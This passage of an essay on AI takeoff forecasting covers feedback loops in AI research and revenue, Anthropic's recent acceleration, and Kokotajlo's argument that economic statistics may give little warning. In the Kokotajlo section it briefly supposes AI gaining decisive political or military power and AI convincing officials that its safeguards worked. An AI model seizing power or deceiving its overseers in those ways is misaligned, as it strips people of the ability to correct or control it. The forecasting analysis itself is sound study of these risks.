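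The two loops can also cross the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the revenue loop has a strength of 0.4 and the research loop 0.5. Alone, the first would multiply outside progress by 1.7 and the second by 2. Together their strength is 0.9, and the multiplier is 10. A third loop with a strength of only 0.1 would bring the total to 1, and progress would accelerate without limit. Showing that each loop is too weak by itself therefore doesn't settle whether progress could accelerate on its own.

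*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then. If the gain was a one-off, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate in 2027, whereas a research loop near the threshold would keep raising that rate.

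AI also does not have to improve at everything for the research loop to work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad abilities that most customers pay for. A company could therefore see its algorithms improve quickly while its products improved slowly. Its revenue would then be a poor measure of the state of its AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs and how the company divides its compute, which would help outsiders judge that research better than sales figures do.

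### Would economic data show a takeoff in time?

Christiano's forecast implies that people will get warning from economic statistics, because AI would visibly speed up the economy before transforming it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that people should not rely on this warning. He thinks the point of no return matters most, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster caused by AI. That point could come years before world output grows noticeably faster.

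He distinguishes two sets of abilities, each with its own delay before it takes effect. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers, and firms must also design products, build factories and get past established competitors. A single very capable system might be enough to gain decisive political or military power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. AI that was good at persuasion, or at convincing officials that its safeguards worked, would need even less. There is no strong reason for the two sets of abilities to arrive together or for their effects to take equally long.

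Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical comparison. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He warns against relying on the example, which has an obvious weakness. The conquests took two centuries and left plenty of evidence besides output, so anyone watching ships and forts could have seen what was happening.

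OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate is about 0.1% of world output, far too little to show in growth statistics, but it has been visible for years and has multiplied more than sixtyfold since the end of 2023. Revenue is therefore a much earlier signal than GDP. It fails, however, if a company keeps its strongest system for its own research, which is the case that worries Kokotajlo most. Davidson thought a company might do this if it expected faster research to be worth more than the sales it gave up.

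In 2023 Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when an AI system could first disempower humanity. He called this estimate especially fragile. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow 23-fold from its October 2026 level to reach $3 trillion, which would take nearly three years if it tripled every year.
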